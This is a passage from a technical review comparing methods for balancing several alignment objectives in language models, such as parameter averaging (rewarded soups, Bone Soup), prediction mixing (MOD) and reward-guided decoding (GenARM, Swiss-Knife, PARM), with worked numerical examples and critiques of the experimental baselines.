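Results from the other models are better evidence that training missed good trade-offs. Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 while its responses shortened from about 1,900 tokens to 650. Under the same training, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.38 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.74 to 0.51 for Ministral 8B. The objectives are therefore compatible for at least some models, and whether a weighted sum finds the good results depends on the starting model.

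Lu and Jiang explain the decline with a covariance law. After a small training step of size η, the average reward on objective m changes by approximately

η × Cov(r_m, s)

where s is the weighted sum and Cov is the covariance between the two across the model's own responses. An objective improves if responses with a high weighted sum also tend to score well on it. Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.20 and a covariance of −0.10 with conciseness. At a preference vector of (0.5, 0.5) the covariance with the weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, so accuracy rises. At (0.3, 0.7) it is 0.06 − 0.07 = −0.01, and accuracy falls. Because the covariance depends on what the model currently writes, its sign can flip partway through a run.

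The law holds only for small steps. In experiments on a programming task and a news summarization task, one objective declined even though its average covariance with the weighted sum was positive.

Lu and Jiang proposed a remedy based on this law, calling it CTWA in February 2026 and COVER in a later version of the paper. It tracks each objective's covariance with the training signal and raises that objective's share of the preference vector whenever the covariance drops below a target. The February version reports strong, balanced results on all three maths objectives, but the later experiments are less encouraging. With low targets, COVER did no better than a fixed weighted sum. With the highest target, accuracy ended at 0.435 instead of 0.358, but accuracy's share of the preference vector rose from 33% to 74% and responses lengthened from 116 to 189 tokens. In news summarization, coverage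 of the source fell from about 0.24 to 0.05 with or without COVER.

Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one objective at the expense of conciseness and does not improve the overall trade-off. This is awkward when building a Pareto front, because the run labelled (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) ends up training for preferences other than equal weights.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to helpfulness and harmlessness. Lu and Jiang found no interference on their one safety dataset, but the toxicity classifier already rated the untuned model 0.999 for harmlessness, so tuning could produce almost no gain for interference to reduce.

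### What a fair baseline requires

The same experiments show how noisy a single point on a front can be. Three runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Base with equal preferences reached an average peak accuracy of 0.663 with a standard deviation of 0.006, but by step 210 the average was 0.307 and the standard deviation 0.171. A front with one such run per preference vector would depend heavily on chance and on when the experimenter stopped each run, so a fair baseline needs several seeds and a stopping rule fixed in advance.

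The set of separately trained models also needs as much tuning as the method it is compared with, and either the same KL penalty or a measurement of how far each model moved from the starting model. The results should appear as numbers as well as plots.

Zhou and colleagues meet the KL condition in their comparison with MORLHF. They used the same β for both methods, measured the KL divergence and plotted it against each reward. At a β of 0.1, the two methods got similar rewards relative to their KL divergence. At 0.5, MODPO had a larger lead in reward but also diverged slightly more. They left KL out of the comparison with parameter mixing, so some of MODPO's advantage there could come from greater divergence.

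Their study is weaker on the other conditions. Their ablations vary MODPO's design but not MORLHF's, and the fronts appear only as plots, without repeated runs at each preference vector. They also tested the models every 0.1 epochs and left out results that were not on any front, which makes the plots easier to read but hides the bad runs and favours whichever method produced a lucky checkpoint.

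Lee and colleagues' summarization comparison meets the condition on seeds. Xie and colleagues published numbers as well as plots, but their question-answering fronts have unequal numbers of points, which biases the hypervolume towards parameter mixing even if the methods are equal in quality.

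## Mixing the parameters of separately trained models

Parameter mixing averages the experts' parameters, which avoids a separate training run for every point on the front. Rame and colleagues named their version rewarded soups after "model soups", an earlier technique that averages models trained for the same goal with different settings. The averaged model gets no training of its own, so its quality depends on how well the network performs with parameters that lie between those of the experts.

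### From two experts to a range of models

In their text experiments, Rame and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, already tuned to follow instructions, and ran PPO once for each reward model. Each run trained only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices that modify the layers of an otherwise frozen network, so the experts share most of their parameters. To serve a preference vector (w₁, w₂), the system computes

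θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two experts' parameters.

The mixing proportions can differ from the preference vector. A developer with some spare prompts can try eleven proportions, score the responses and keep the mixture with the highest weighted sum of scores for that user. On image captioning, both this search and using the preference vector as the proportions came close to the best available mixture.

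One of the paper's examples is a news story about vigilantes in Malawi who attacked people they suspected of being vampires. The expert for summary quality wrote a long sentence covering the killings and the reaction of the United Nations and the US embassy. The expert for faithfulness wrote only that vigilante violence had caused widespread panic and death. As the faithfulness expert's share rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the summaries lost most of the details, but every mixture wrote coherent English.

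### Why averaging can work

Averaging fails for networks trained from scratch, as Rame and colleagues note. It needs a property called linear mode connectivity, which they extend to several rewards. For every objective k, the averaged model must score at least as well as the average of the experts' scores:

R_k(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂) ≥ w₁R_k(θ₁) + w₂R_k(θ₂)

This condition is easy to meet, since a system that sent each query to one of the two experts at random, in the proportions w₁ and w₂, would reach the right-hand side exactly. Choosing between the helpfulness and harmlessness experts of Shi and colleagues with equal probability would average 0.54 on helpfulness and 0.24 on harmlessness. For a user who cares equally about both, the combined score is 0.39, about the same as either expert alone. Averaging parameters is worthwhile only if the front extends well beyond the straight line between the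 experts.

Mixing parameters should work well because a network's output changes almost in proportion to its parameters when the changes are small. Rame and colleagues show that the averaged network's output then matches the average of the experts' outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the experts. Starting the experts from the same pre-trained network keeps that distance small. Longer training could push them too far apart, but the mixtures still did well when Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training steps for news summarization and captioning.

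Averaging parameters introduces no error if tuning changes only the last layer, which multiplies the network's internal representation of the text by a matrix to get one score per candidate token. Averaging the experts' matrices then averages these scores, which is what prediction mixing amounts to, so the two methods pick the same token. Real tuning also changes earlier layers, so the methods give different results. On captioning, Rame and colleagues got better results from averaging the experts' predictions than from averaging their parameters, but averaging predictions took twice as much compute at inference.

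### The theory for quadratic rewards

Rame and colleagues prove that averaging is optimal in a simplified setting. They treat each reward as a function of the model's parameters that peaks at the expert and falls off with squared distance:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i × ‖θ − θ_i‖²

Here η_i sets how steeply the score drops. The parameters that maximize the weighted sum are then an average of the experts, in proportions w₁η₁ to w₂η₂. The best model for any preference vector therefore lies between the experts, but its mixing proportions may differ from the preference weights. If the second reward is four times as steep as the first, a user who weights the rewards equally should get 20% of the first expert and 80% of the second.

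The result weakens when the steepness also differs from one parameter to the next, because each parameter then needs its own proportion and averaging applies the same one to all of them. The resulting loss depends on M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness at any one parameter. If the preferences are equal and each objective loses the same amount, Δ, when one expert replaces the other, the loss is at most 2.8% of Δ for M = 2, 16.7% for M = 10, and never more than 25%. Other merging techniques allow a separate proportion for each parameter, but they require estimates of steepness that are hard to compute for billions of parameters.

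A two-parameter example from Xie and colleagues shows both kinds of error. The first reward, −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)², peaks at (1, 1). The second, −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)², peaks at (3, −1) and is four times as steep in y. An even split gives the following results.

| Choice of parameters | x | y | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average of the two experts | 2 | 0 | −3.50 |
| Best point on the line between the experts | 2.43 | −0.43 | −2.86 |
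| Best possible point | 2 | −0.6 | −2.60 |

Most of the loss comes from using the preference vector as the mixing proportions, and a developer can recover that part by testing other proportions. No average of these two experts can recover the remaining 0.26.

### Why the best model can lie elsewhere

Real training includes the KL penalty, and a language model's score is not a quadratic function of its parameters. Shi and colleagues prove that under the KL penalty, and most of the related penalties they consider, the best model for a weighted sum of rewards is not guaranteed to lie between the experts' parameters. In the exact solution, a response's log-probability rises in proportion to its reward, so the best model for a weighted sum of rewards averages the experts' log-probabilities. Averaging parameters does the same only if log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, and they generally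 are not.

A made-up model with two parameters, u and v, shows what can go wrong. It scores three possible responses, giving u × v to A, u − v to B and 0 to C, and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. Products like u × v arise in real networks because each layer multiplies the output of the one before. The starting model has u = v = 1, and β is 1. The first objective gives A and B a reward of 3 each, and the second gives A 3 and B −3. Both give C 0.

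| Model | u | v | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expert for the first objective | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Expert for the second objective | 1 | 4 | 4 | −3 |
| Equal average of the experts | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Best model for an even split | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The best model is no larger than the experts, but it is not on the line between them. B's score is 0 only at the midpoint of that line, where A's score is too high. The averaged model has a higher weighted reward than the best model (2.99 against 2.89) because it moved further from the starting model. After the KL penalty, it is slightly worse (2.46 against 2.48). A plot of rewards alone would make the averaged model appear better than the best model.

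The example also shows that the loss can be small. The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so experiments are needed to measure the loss in real models.

### How rewarded soups compared with per-preference training

Rame and colleagues tested the method on text, images and a simulated robot, using the same training procedure for the experts and for per-preference training. Three of the comparisons have full fronts from both methods and a published hypervolume. Here hypervolume is the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better, the reverse of the usual convention.

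| Task | Objectives | Rewarded soups | Per-preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summarization | Summary quality, faithfulness | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summarization | Summary quality, faithfulness | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captioning | Two measures of word overlap | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Per-preference training did about 7% better than rewarded soups on news. On Reddit posts, rewarded soups did less than 1% better, which is too small a difference to show an advantage without repeated runs. The two Reddit objectives also hardly conflict, so similar results there are weak evidence about how the methods compare when objectives do conflict.

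The remaining text tasks were answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as a helpful assistant. On each, the mixed front passed through the result of a single per-preference run that weighted the rewards equally. The reward models for these tasks all score answers for adequacy and differ mainly in architecture and training, so they should conflict even less than the summarization pair.

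Results outside text were more varied. In image generation, the experimenters tuned a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters on two scorers of visual appeal, one trained on photographs and the other partly on manga. The mixed front was better than the per-preference one. Mixing 10% or 20% of the second expert into the first even raised the first scorer's rating. With a detector of unsafe images as a third reward, per-preference training scored higher. That detector tends to rate low-quality images as safer, so it conflicts with the other two rewards.

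Captioning results were similarly split. Of the two objectives in the table, BLEU-1 measures how many of the model's words appear in human-written captions, and ROUGE measures how many of the human captions' words the model used. Mixing did clearly better than per-preference training when ROUGE was paired with BLEU-4, which counts four-word sequences and is closer to ROUGE than BLEU-1 is. Per-preference training did better when one objective was METEOR, which also accepts synonyms and lowers scores on the other measures when a model trains on it. For a simulated humanoid that had to balance speed against effort, a single per-preference run with equal weights on both was slightly above the mixed front.

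Rame and colleagues conclude that mixing gains most when the rewards are similar and is likely to do worse when they are fully opposed. Both theories imply the same, since opposed rewards push the experts further apart and make their steepness differ more. This is a drawback, because users most need to adjust the balance between conflicting goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Rame and colleagues also suggest that averaging reduces the random variation of individual runs, which could explain why mixtures sometimes beat models trained for the same preference.

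One remedy is to train one or two models for intermediate preferences and include them in the mix. On captioning, averaging the experts with a model trained for an even split improved the front, so the original mixtures were not the best available. For the three image rewards, Rame and colleagues propose training one model on all the rewards together and then tuning each expert from that model.

All of these comparisons use automatic scores. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) also averages the parameters of one expert model per preference dimension, and its model-judged and human evaluations ranked merging and per-preference training differently. A small lead for either method in reward-model scores is therefore poor evidence of what people would prefer.

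### Bone Soup: training the experts on blends

In Bone Soup, Xie and colleagues still average the experts' parameters, but they train each expert on a blend of all the rewards with one objective dominant. With two objectives and a blend setting b of 0.7, the first expert trains on 0.7 of the first reward plus 0.3 of the second, and the other expert trains on the reverse. With more objectives, the dominant reward gets b and the others split the rest equally. In the two-parameter example above, a blend setting of 0.6 puts the experts at (2.2, −0.71) and (1.8, −0.45). Their equal average has a weighted sum of −2.601, close to the best possible −2.600.

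The preference vector can no longer serve directly as the mixing proportions. A user who wants (0.7, 0.3) should get the first expert unmixed, since that is the blend it trained on. Bone Soup therefore finds the proportions λ₁ and λ₂ that reproduce the user's preference vector from the two blends. For two objectives the solution is

λ₁ = (w₁ − (1 − b)) / (2b − 1), λ₂ = 1 − λ₁

At b = 0.7, a preference vector of (0.6, 0.4) gives λ₁ = 0.75 and λ₂ = 0.25. For (1, 0), λ₁ is 1.75 and λ₂ is −0.75, so the system extrapolates beyond the first expert, away from the second.

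The results depend on this conversion. When Xie and colleagues used the preference vector directly as the mixing proportions for the same blended experts, the front for factuality against completeness was worse than that of rewarded soups, and the other two question-answering fronts were only slightly better.

Blended rewards also made training steadier. When PPO used a single reward, the KL divergence tended to spike, and training had to stop early. An expert trained mostly on factuality, with some of the other rewards mixed in, ended up more factual than one trained on factuality alone. This is probably because the reward models make different mistakes, so a response that exploits one is less likely to exploit the others.

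The main results use the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and small reward models. The second baseline is prediction mixing (MOD). Higher hypervolume is better here.

| Objectives | Rewarded soups | MOD | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness, humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness, summary quality | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

Part of Bone Soup's lead may come from an extra step. After merging, Xie and colleagues push the model further from the starting model by a factor they choose on validation data. They report that this improves the front, but hypervolume does not account for the added KL penalty.

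Lee and colleagues left this step out because the published code tunes the factor on data that overlaps with the training set, but Bone Soup still outperformed rewarded soups. Over five training runs at b = 0.7 on BeaverTails, its average hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness was 9.48, compared with 8.79 for rewarded soups, with standard deviations of about 0.1. For humour and helpfulness it was 6.98 against 5.54, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.14. On both pairs, Bone Soup also scored higher on its worst-served preference than rewarded soups did on theirs. This is the best evidence that blended experts are better than single-objective ones, because the researchers who ran the comparison have a competing method.

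### How much the blend setting matters

Xie and colleagues choose b by training with values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the usual steps and keeping the value with the largest hypervolume. For question answering with T5-large, 0.6 gave the largest hypervolume in the short runs on all three pairs of objectives. Full training gave the following hypervolumes.

| Objectives | Rewarded soups | b = 0.8 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.6 |
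|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality, relevance | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Completeness, relevance | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Factuality, completeness | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

All three settings beat rewarded soups on every pair, but none was best on all of them, and Xie and colleagues conclude that the choice of setting has little effect. They also tried eight sets of unequal blends on the same task. Every set had a better average rank than rewarded soups, and the best tied with the regular blends at b = 0.7, so the exact blend seems to matter less than using one at all.

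In October 2026, Lee and colleagues disagreed, saying that Bone Soup is strong on humour and helpfulness but sensitive to b, and that its front collapses at some settings, including the recommended 0.6.

The formula for the proportions suggests a reason. As b approaches 0.5, the experts train on nearly the same blend and become more alike, so the system has to extrapolate further to reach the ends of the front. The table shows the proportions needed for a preference vector of (1, 0). The last column gives the size of the error in the merged model's parameters relative to the error in each expert's, assuming the experts' errors are random, independent and equal in size.

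| Blend setting b | Proportions for (1, 0) | Grid points reached without extrapolation | Relative error at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rewarded soups) | 1 and 0 | 11 of 11 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 and −0.33 | 7 of 11 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.75 and −0.75 | 5 of 11 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 3 and −2 | 3 of 11 | 3.6 |

At 0.6, eight of the eleven usual preference vectors need a negative proportion of one expert. Shi and colleagues say parameter merging does not work with a mix of positive and negative preferences. Rame and colleagues had some success with extrapolation on captioning, where a negative proportion lowered the corresponding reward.

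Both findings may be right, because Xie and colleagues varied b on question answering and Reddit summaries but did not report the same test for the dialogue tasks. A developer who uses Bone Soup should check the whole front at full training length, particularly its ends, before relying on a setting from short runs. A value of 0.7 is safer on the evidence so far. A value of 0.8 needs even less extrapolation but loses some of the benefit of blending on two of the three question-answering pairs.

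### Routing between merged experts

Rewarded soups and Bone Soup both apply one set of proportions to the whole network. Hierarchical experts (HoE), which Li, Du and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, adds a small amount of training for intermediate preferences. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the method starts from one finished model per objective. It subtracts the starting model's parameters from each finished model's and compresses the difference into a low-rank adapter by singular value decomposition, which approximates a large matrix with a few components. Merging supplies further adapters. The developer then freezes the adapters and the underlying model and trains only small routers, one per chosen preference, that determine how to combine the adapters closest to the user's preference vector.

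HoE thus falls between mixing and per-preference training. Its routers can learn a better combination than a fixed formula gives, and they are much smaller than a full model. Its developers call it "predominantly training-free", but the first limitation they list is the tuning runs that produced the original experts. Lee and colleagues did not include HoE in their experiments, including the five-run comparison that tested Bone Soup and rewarded soups.

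## Mixing the predictions of several models while they write

HoE still has to train a router for each chosen preference. Prediction mixing needs no training after the experts are trained. It only multiplies their next-token probabilities, each raised to the power of its preference weight. This rule has a better theoretical basis than parameter averaging, for which Shi and colleagues proved that no general guarantee exists. The rule would give exactly the model that per-preference training aims for if the experts were perfect and the system could choose among whole responses, but real systems meet neither condition.

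### Why the product of the experts is the right model

With the KL penalty, the ideal expert for the first objective gives a response y the probability

π₁(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r₁(y)/β) / Z₁

where Z₁ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ideal expert for the second objective has the same form. For a preference vector (w₁, w₂), the product of the two is

π₁(y)^w₁ × π₂(y)^w₂ = π_ref(y)^(w₁+w₂) × exp((w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y))/β) / (Z₁^w₁ × Z₂^w₂)

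The preferences sum to 1, so the starting model appears in the product exactly once. The constants at the end are the same for every response, so rescaling removes them. This leaves the starting model times exp(weighted sum/β), which is the ideal model for the weighted sum. The same steps work for any number of objectives.

The system needs no reward models to do this, because each expert's reward can be recovered from its probabilities and the reference model's. Rearranging the first formula gives r₁(y) = β × log(π₁(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, a relation MODPO also uses. The identity covers only weighted sums, so decoding for whichever objective is doing worst needs a different rule.

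The experts must also share a starting model and a value of β. If one expert trained with β at 0.1 and the other with β at 0.2, the product contains exp(w₁r₁/0.1 + w₂r₂/0.2), so a user who asks for an even split gets a balance of (0.67, 0.33). Exponents of 1/3 for the first expert and 2/3 for the second would restore the even split.

The mixing rule depends on the type of penalty, and Shi and colleagues derive versions for several alternatives to the usual KL penalty. With forward KL, which measures the divergence in the opposite direction, the rule takes the harmonic mean of the experts' probabilities instead of the geometric mean, so a low probability from one expert lowers the result more. If two equally weighted experts give a token 50% and 1%, the geometric mean is 7.1% and the harmonic mean is 2.0%.

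All the penalties that allow such a rule get steeper without limit as a response's probability approaches zero, so every expert keeps some probability on every response. Other penalties, such as total variation, let an expert drop a response completely. Shi and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only the models' outputs can then do arbitrarily badly.

### A compromise that neither expert would write

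An example adapted from Shi and colleagues shows what the mix depends on. The starting model gives equal probability to each of four possible answers to a prompt, and β is 0.1. The last column assumes that both experts give the compromise answer a hundredth of the probability they should.

| Answer | Rewards | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Equal mix | Equal mix, compromise underrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
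| Favourite of expert 1 | (1, −1) | 99.3% | 0.0000002% | 0.7% | 22% |
| Favourite of expert 2 | (−1, 1) | 0.0000002% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 22% |
| Compromise | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.67% | 0.67% | 98% | 33% |
| Bland answer | (0, 0) | 0.0045% | 0.0045% | 0.7% | 22% |

Each expert would write the compromise about once in 150 attempts, but the equal mix writes it 98% of the time. Each expert's favourite has a tiny probability under the other expert, so its geometric mean is only 0.0045%, while the compromise's is 0.67%. This is the right result for a user who cares equally about both objectives, because the compromise has the highest weighted sum.

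The result depends on the experts giving accurate probabilities to answers they almost never write. If both give the compromise a probability 100 times too low, the average weighted reward of the mix falls from 0.49 to 0.17. If only one does, the mix still gives the compromise a probability of 83%. Training does little to prevent such errors, because an expert learns from the responses it samples, and it samples the compromise less and less as training moves it towards its preferred answer. Per-preference training for an even split avoids this problem because the model starts by writing the compromise a quarter of the time, and that share grows during training.

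The version that Shi and colleagues give has no penalty, so each expert puts all its probability on its highest-reward answer and none on the other two. Swapping the rewards of those two would leave both experts unchanged, so no mixing rule could identify the compromise. A small β comes close to this. At β = 0.05, a perfect mix would give the compromise a probability of 99.99%, but each expert would write it only once in about 22,000 attempts.

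Shi and colleagues also put a limit on the damage from imperfect experts. Their bound uses two quantities:

- L is the largest error in log-probability that any expert makes on any response, compared with the ideal expert.
- C is a cap on the KL divergence of the experts, both real and ideal, from the starting model.

The mix's score, including the KL penalty and divided by β, is then at most 2 × exp(C) × L below the best possible score. If C is 0.5 and L is 0.1, the gap is at most 0.33. Shi and colleagues argue that C is small in practice because the penalty and early stopping keep the experts close to the starting model.

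The bound becomes useless when the experts have moved far. In the example with the underrated compromise, C is about 8.5 and L about 4.6, so the bound allows a loss of about 46,000, while the actual loss is 2.0. L is also hard to measure because it is the worst error over all possible responses, most of which never appear in a sample.

### Choosing one token at a time

The identity applies to whole responses, and a system cannot list them all. MOD therefore computes the product for each candidate next token and picks the token with the highest value. This greedy decoding commits to each token without looking ahead.

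In a made-up example, two experts both open a reply with "Sure" 60% of the time and with "Maybe" 40% of the time. After "Sure", the first expert nearly always continues with instructions (99%) and the second nearly always with a warning (99%). After "Maybe", both write the same sentence. An equal mix over whole responses gives the "Maybe" reply a probability of 77%, because the experts agree on all of it. But greedy decoding picks "Sure", because 60% beats 40%, and then has to choose between two continuations that are each very unlikely under one of the experts.

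Shi and colleagues prove that if the system found the response with the highest product, no response with an equal or higher weighted reward would be more probable under the starting model. The system would therefore get its reward while departing as little as possible from ordinary text. Their algorithm can track several partial responses at once, a technique called beam search, which would keep the "Maybe" reply from being discarded. Their experiments used a single beam, which is greedy decoding, and they list the step from responses to tokens among the method's limitations.

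They also could not measure how far the mix moved from the starting model, because greedy decoding returns one response per prompt, not a distribution over responses. They instead printed example responses to show that the text stayed normal. Their fronts therefore plot rewards without the KL penalty, though the identity concerns rewards and the penalty together.

### How MOD performed

Shi and colleagues compared MOD with rewarded soups on every task except one that mixed models of different sizes. They compared it with per-preference training only on the Reddit summaries, the assistant task and the safety data. Most of the models had 7 billion parameters. In the summarization and assistant tasks, small reward models provided both the training rewards and the evaluation scores.

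On Reddit summaries, MOD's front for quality and faithfulness generally lay above those of both rewarded soups and MORLHF. This is weak evidence about trade-offs because quality and faithfulness hardly conflict. MOD's lead over MORLHF could also come from moving further from the starting model, or from running two networks instead of one.

On the assistant task, MOD clearly beat rewarded soups on all three pairs of objectives but fell behind MORLHF on harmlessness against humour. Shi and colleagues plotted these fronts without reporting hypervolumes, so the size of the gaps is hard to judge. Xie and colleagues later reported hypervolumes for rewarded soups and MOD that were within 3% of each other on all three pairs they tested, with rewarded soups ahead on one.

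The best-known result comes from the test with three objectives, where MOD was 12.8% better overall than rewarded soups. That figure is for one preference vector, the even split, where the weighted sums were 0.44 and 0.39. The percentage means little because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score would shrink the improvement to 3.6%, even though the responses would be the same.

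Shi and colleagues scored ten mixed preference vectors, and the table shows five of them. The last column comes from applying each preference vector to the scores of the three experts.

| Preference (helpful, harmless, humour) | MOD | Rewarded soups | Best single expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.65 (humour) |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 (humour) |
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 (harmlessness) |
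| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 (humour) |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 (helpfulness) |

MOD beat rewarded soups on seven of the ten weightings. Rewarded soups won on the other three, all of which put at least 0.4 on helpfulness. But for every weighting, one of the unmixed experts had a higher weighted sum than either mixture. A developer who cared only about these sums could have skipped mixing and sent each user to the best expert for their weighting.

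This does not contradict the identity, which guarantees the best score after the KL penalty. Experts that pull in opposite directions partly cancel out, so a mixture of them probably stays closer to the starting model and earns less reward. Nobody measured whether the saving in KL makes up for the lost reward. The weighted sum also misses a benefit of the mixtures that some users will care about. At the even split, MOD scored 0.15 on helpfulness, while the humour expert scored −0.11.

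The safety experiment used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, with one expert for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Shi and colleagues trained the experts with DPO under four different penalties. MOD's front was generally above that of rewarded soups under all four penalties. Under the usual KL penalty, MOD's front was slightly below MODPO's, which they averaged over three training runs. MODPO does not work with the other three penalties. The scores came from only 200 prompts.

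To test MOD with weaker experts, Shi and colleagues stopped training early on HelpSteer, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The three experts were trained for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and a reward model scored every response on five attributes. With equal weights and the KL penalty, MOD averaged 59.5, rewarded soups 57.8 and the best of the three experts 59.0. MOD beat rewarded soups under all four penalties, by 1.6 to 4.7 points, and beat the best single expert under two. Stopping early weakens an expert but also keeps it near the starting model, which makes C small, so this is a fairly easy test of the bound.

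Another experiment shows an advantage of working only with outputs. In each attention layer, a network multiplies two sets of parameters called queries and keys, so reversing the sign of both leaves the output unchanged. Shi and colleagues reversed these signs in the last two layers of one T5-large expert, so its parameters no longer lined up with those of the other expert. Rewarded soups became noticeably worse, while MOD was unaffected. The two methods had done about equally well before the change, and experts that start from the same model and train normally are unlikely to differ in this way.

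MOD can also combine models that have no common starting point, though the identity no longer applies. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality, and scored the results on standard benchmarks instead of reward models. The coding model alone solved 41.7% of the coding problems and 33% of the maths problems. With preferences of 0.75 for coding, 0.1 for safety and 0.15 for quality, the mix solved 45.1% of the coding problems and 44% of the maths problems. With an even split, it solved only 22.0% of the coding problems, fewer than any of the three models alone. The researchers tried three preference vectors without tuning them, so the results don't show how to choose the proportions.

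### Guiding a frozen model with reward models

MOD requires a developer to tune a copy of the full model for every objective. The identity suggests a cheaper arrangement. Each ideal expert is the starting model times exp(reward/β), so a system can leave the starting model alone and get the second factor from somewhere else. Shi and colleagues describe one way, in which the developer tunes small experts and uses them to steer a large model that never trains:

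large model × (small expert 1)^w₁ × (small expert 2)^w₂ / small starting model

Dividing by the small starting model cancels everything in the small experts except their rewards.

An ordinary reward model can't supply that factor directly, because it scores finished responses and the system needs a score for each possible next token. Scoring half-written text gives inaccurate results, since the reward model never saw such text in training. Finishing the response for every candidate token and scoring the results is very slow. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoid both problems by using a reward model that has the form of a language model. The reward for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities this model gives to its tokens:

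r(y) = log π_r(y₁) + log π_r(y₂) + …

where each probability depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Training uses the usual human comparisons and pushes the sum for the preferred response above the sum for the other one. In an illustration for the prompt "What's an effective way to deal with people who disagree with me?", a model trained for harmlessness gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel".

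Xu and colleagues show that the restriction to log-probabilities does not, in principle, rule out any reward. Dividing exp(r) by its sum over all responses gives a probability distribution whose logarithm differs from r only by a constant for each prompt, and this constant does not affect the ideal model.

For several objectives, GenARM trains one of these reward models per objective. The probability of the next token is then proportional to

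π_ref × π_r1^(w₁/β) × π_r2^(w₂/β)

Suppose β is 0.5 and the user wants an even split between helpfulness and harmlessness, so both exponents are 1. The frozen model gives "ignore" a probability of 40% and "respect" 20%. The helpfulness reward model gives them 40% and 30%, and the harmlessness reward model gives them 10% and 60%. The products are 0.016 for "ignore" and 0.036 for "respect", so "respect" becomes more than twice as likely as "ignore".

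GenARM also rescales the probabilities at every step, so it has the same gap between tokens and whole responses. But it samples from the result instead of taking the top token, so its distance from the frozen model can be measured. Xu and colleagues report that with a single objective it matches DPO and does much better than earlier ways of guiding a frozen model. A reward model with 7 billion parameters can also guide a model with 70 billion, so the developer doesn't have to tune the large one.

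Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, object that GenARM must run every reward model for every token, and that separately trained reward models can conflict when added together, so that users don't get the balance they asked for. The identity implies that the second problem would not arise with perfect reward models. As in the compromise example, it comes from errors that are harmless in each model alone but matter when the models are combined. A difference in scale between the reward models has the same effect as a difference in β.

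### Correcting the scales: Swiss-Knife

Swiss-Knife, which Karmakar and colleagues released in September 2026, keeps the scorers separate and corrects their scales while the system writes. It works in five steps, choosing between longer pieces of text rather than mixing next-token probabilities.

1. A 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, writes seven candidates for the next piece of the response.
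2. Three scorers rate each candidate for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each scorer is a low-rank adapter on the same frozen 7-billion-parameter model, trained with DPO. The score is β times the average log-ratio between the adapter's probability for each token and the frozen model's, which is the reward formula from the identity.
3. The system rescales each scorer's seven scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then takes the weighted sum.
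4. The candidates play five rounds of matches, with ratings like those in chess. The result of a match depends on the gap between the two scores and on how uncertain the scorers are. Half of the gap comes from how probable the small model finds each text.
5. The system picks the next piece at random, favouring candidates with high ratings and scores.

When Karmakar and colleagues switched off the rescaling on half of their prompts, a combined score for quality, safety and honesty fell from 0.741 to 0.524. Quality and honesty fell sharply while safety hardly changed. They had expected this because the harmlessness scores were more widely spread.

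The main comparison covers seven preference vectors with 120 prompts each. Swiss-Knife had the largest hypervolume, 0.580, while rewarded soups and the untuned model were both near 0.5. Picking the best of seven complete responses scored 0.471, and ARGS, which adds a reward signal to the frozen model's token scores, scored 0.396. MOD had the lowest score, 0.163.

The figure for MOD probably reflects an error in the baseline. When a preference vector puts all the weight on one objective, MOD and rewarded soups both reduce to the same expert and should get nearly the same scores. But the helpfulness expert's quality score was 0.363 under MOD and 0.714 under rewarded soups, and the honesty expert's was 0.326 and 0.700. Both methods used the same sampling settings, and MOD's quality stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 at all seven preference vectors, whichever expert they favored. MOD's very high refusal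 rate may have the same cause. This comparison is therefore poor evidence about prediction mixing.

Swiss-Knife's lead is also hard to interpret. The small model that writes its candidates is already tuned to follow instructions, and that model's rating of them counts for half of every match. Karmakar and colleagues did not test the model writing alone, so some of the gain in quality may come from it rather than the scorers. Swiss-Knife again responded weakly to the preference vector, as its combined score varied by 0.028 across the seven vectors, compared with 0.030 for the untuned model.

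### Training one reward model for all the balances

PARM deals with conflicting reward models by training one for all the objectives together. It has the same form as GenARM's, but its parameters depend on the preference vector:

θ(w) = θ₀ + s × B × W(w) × A

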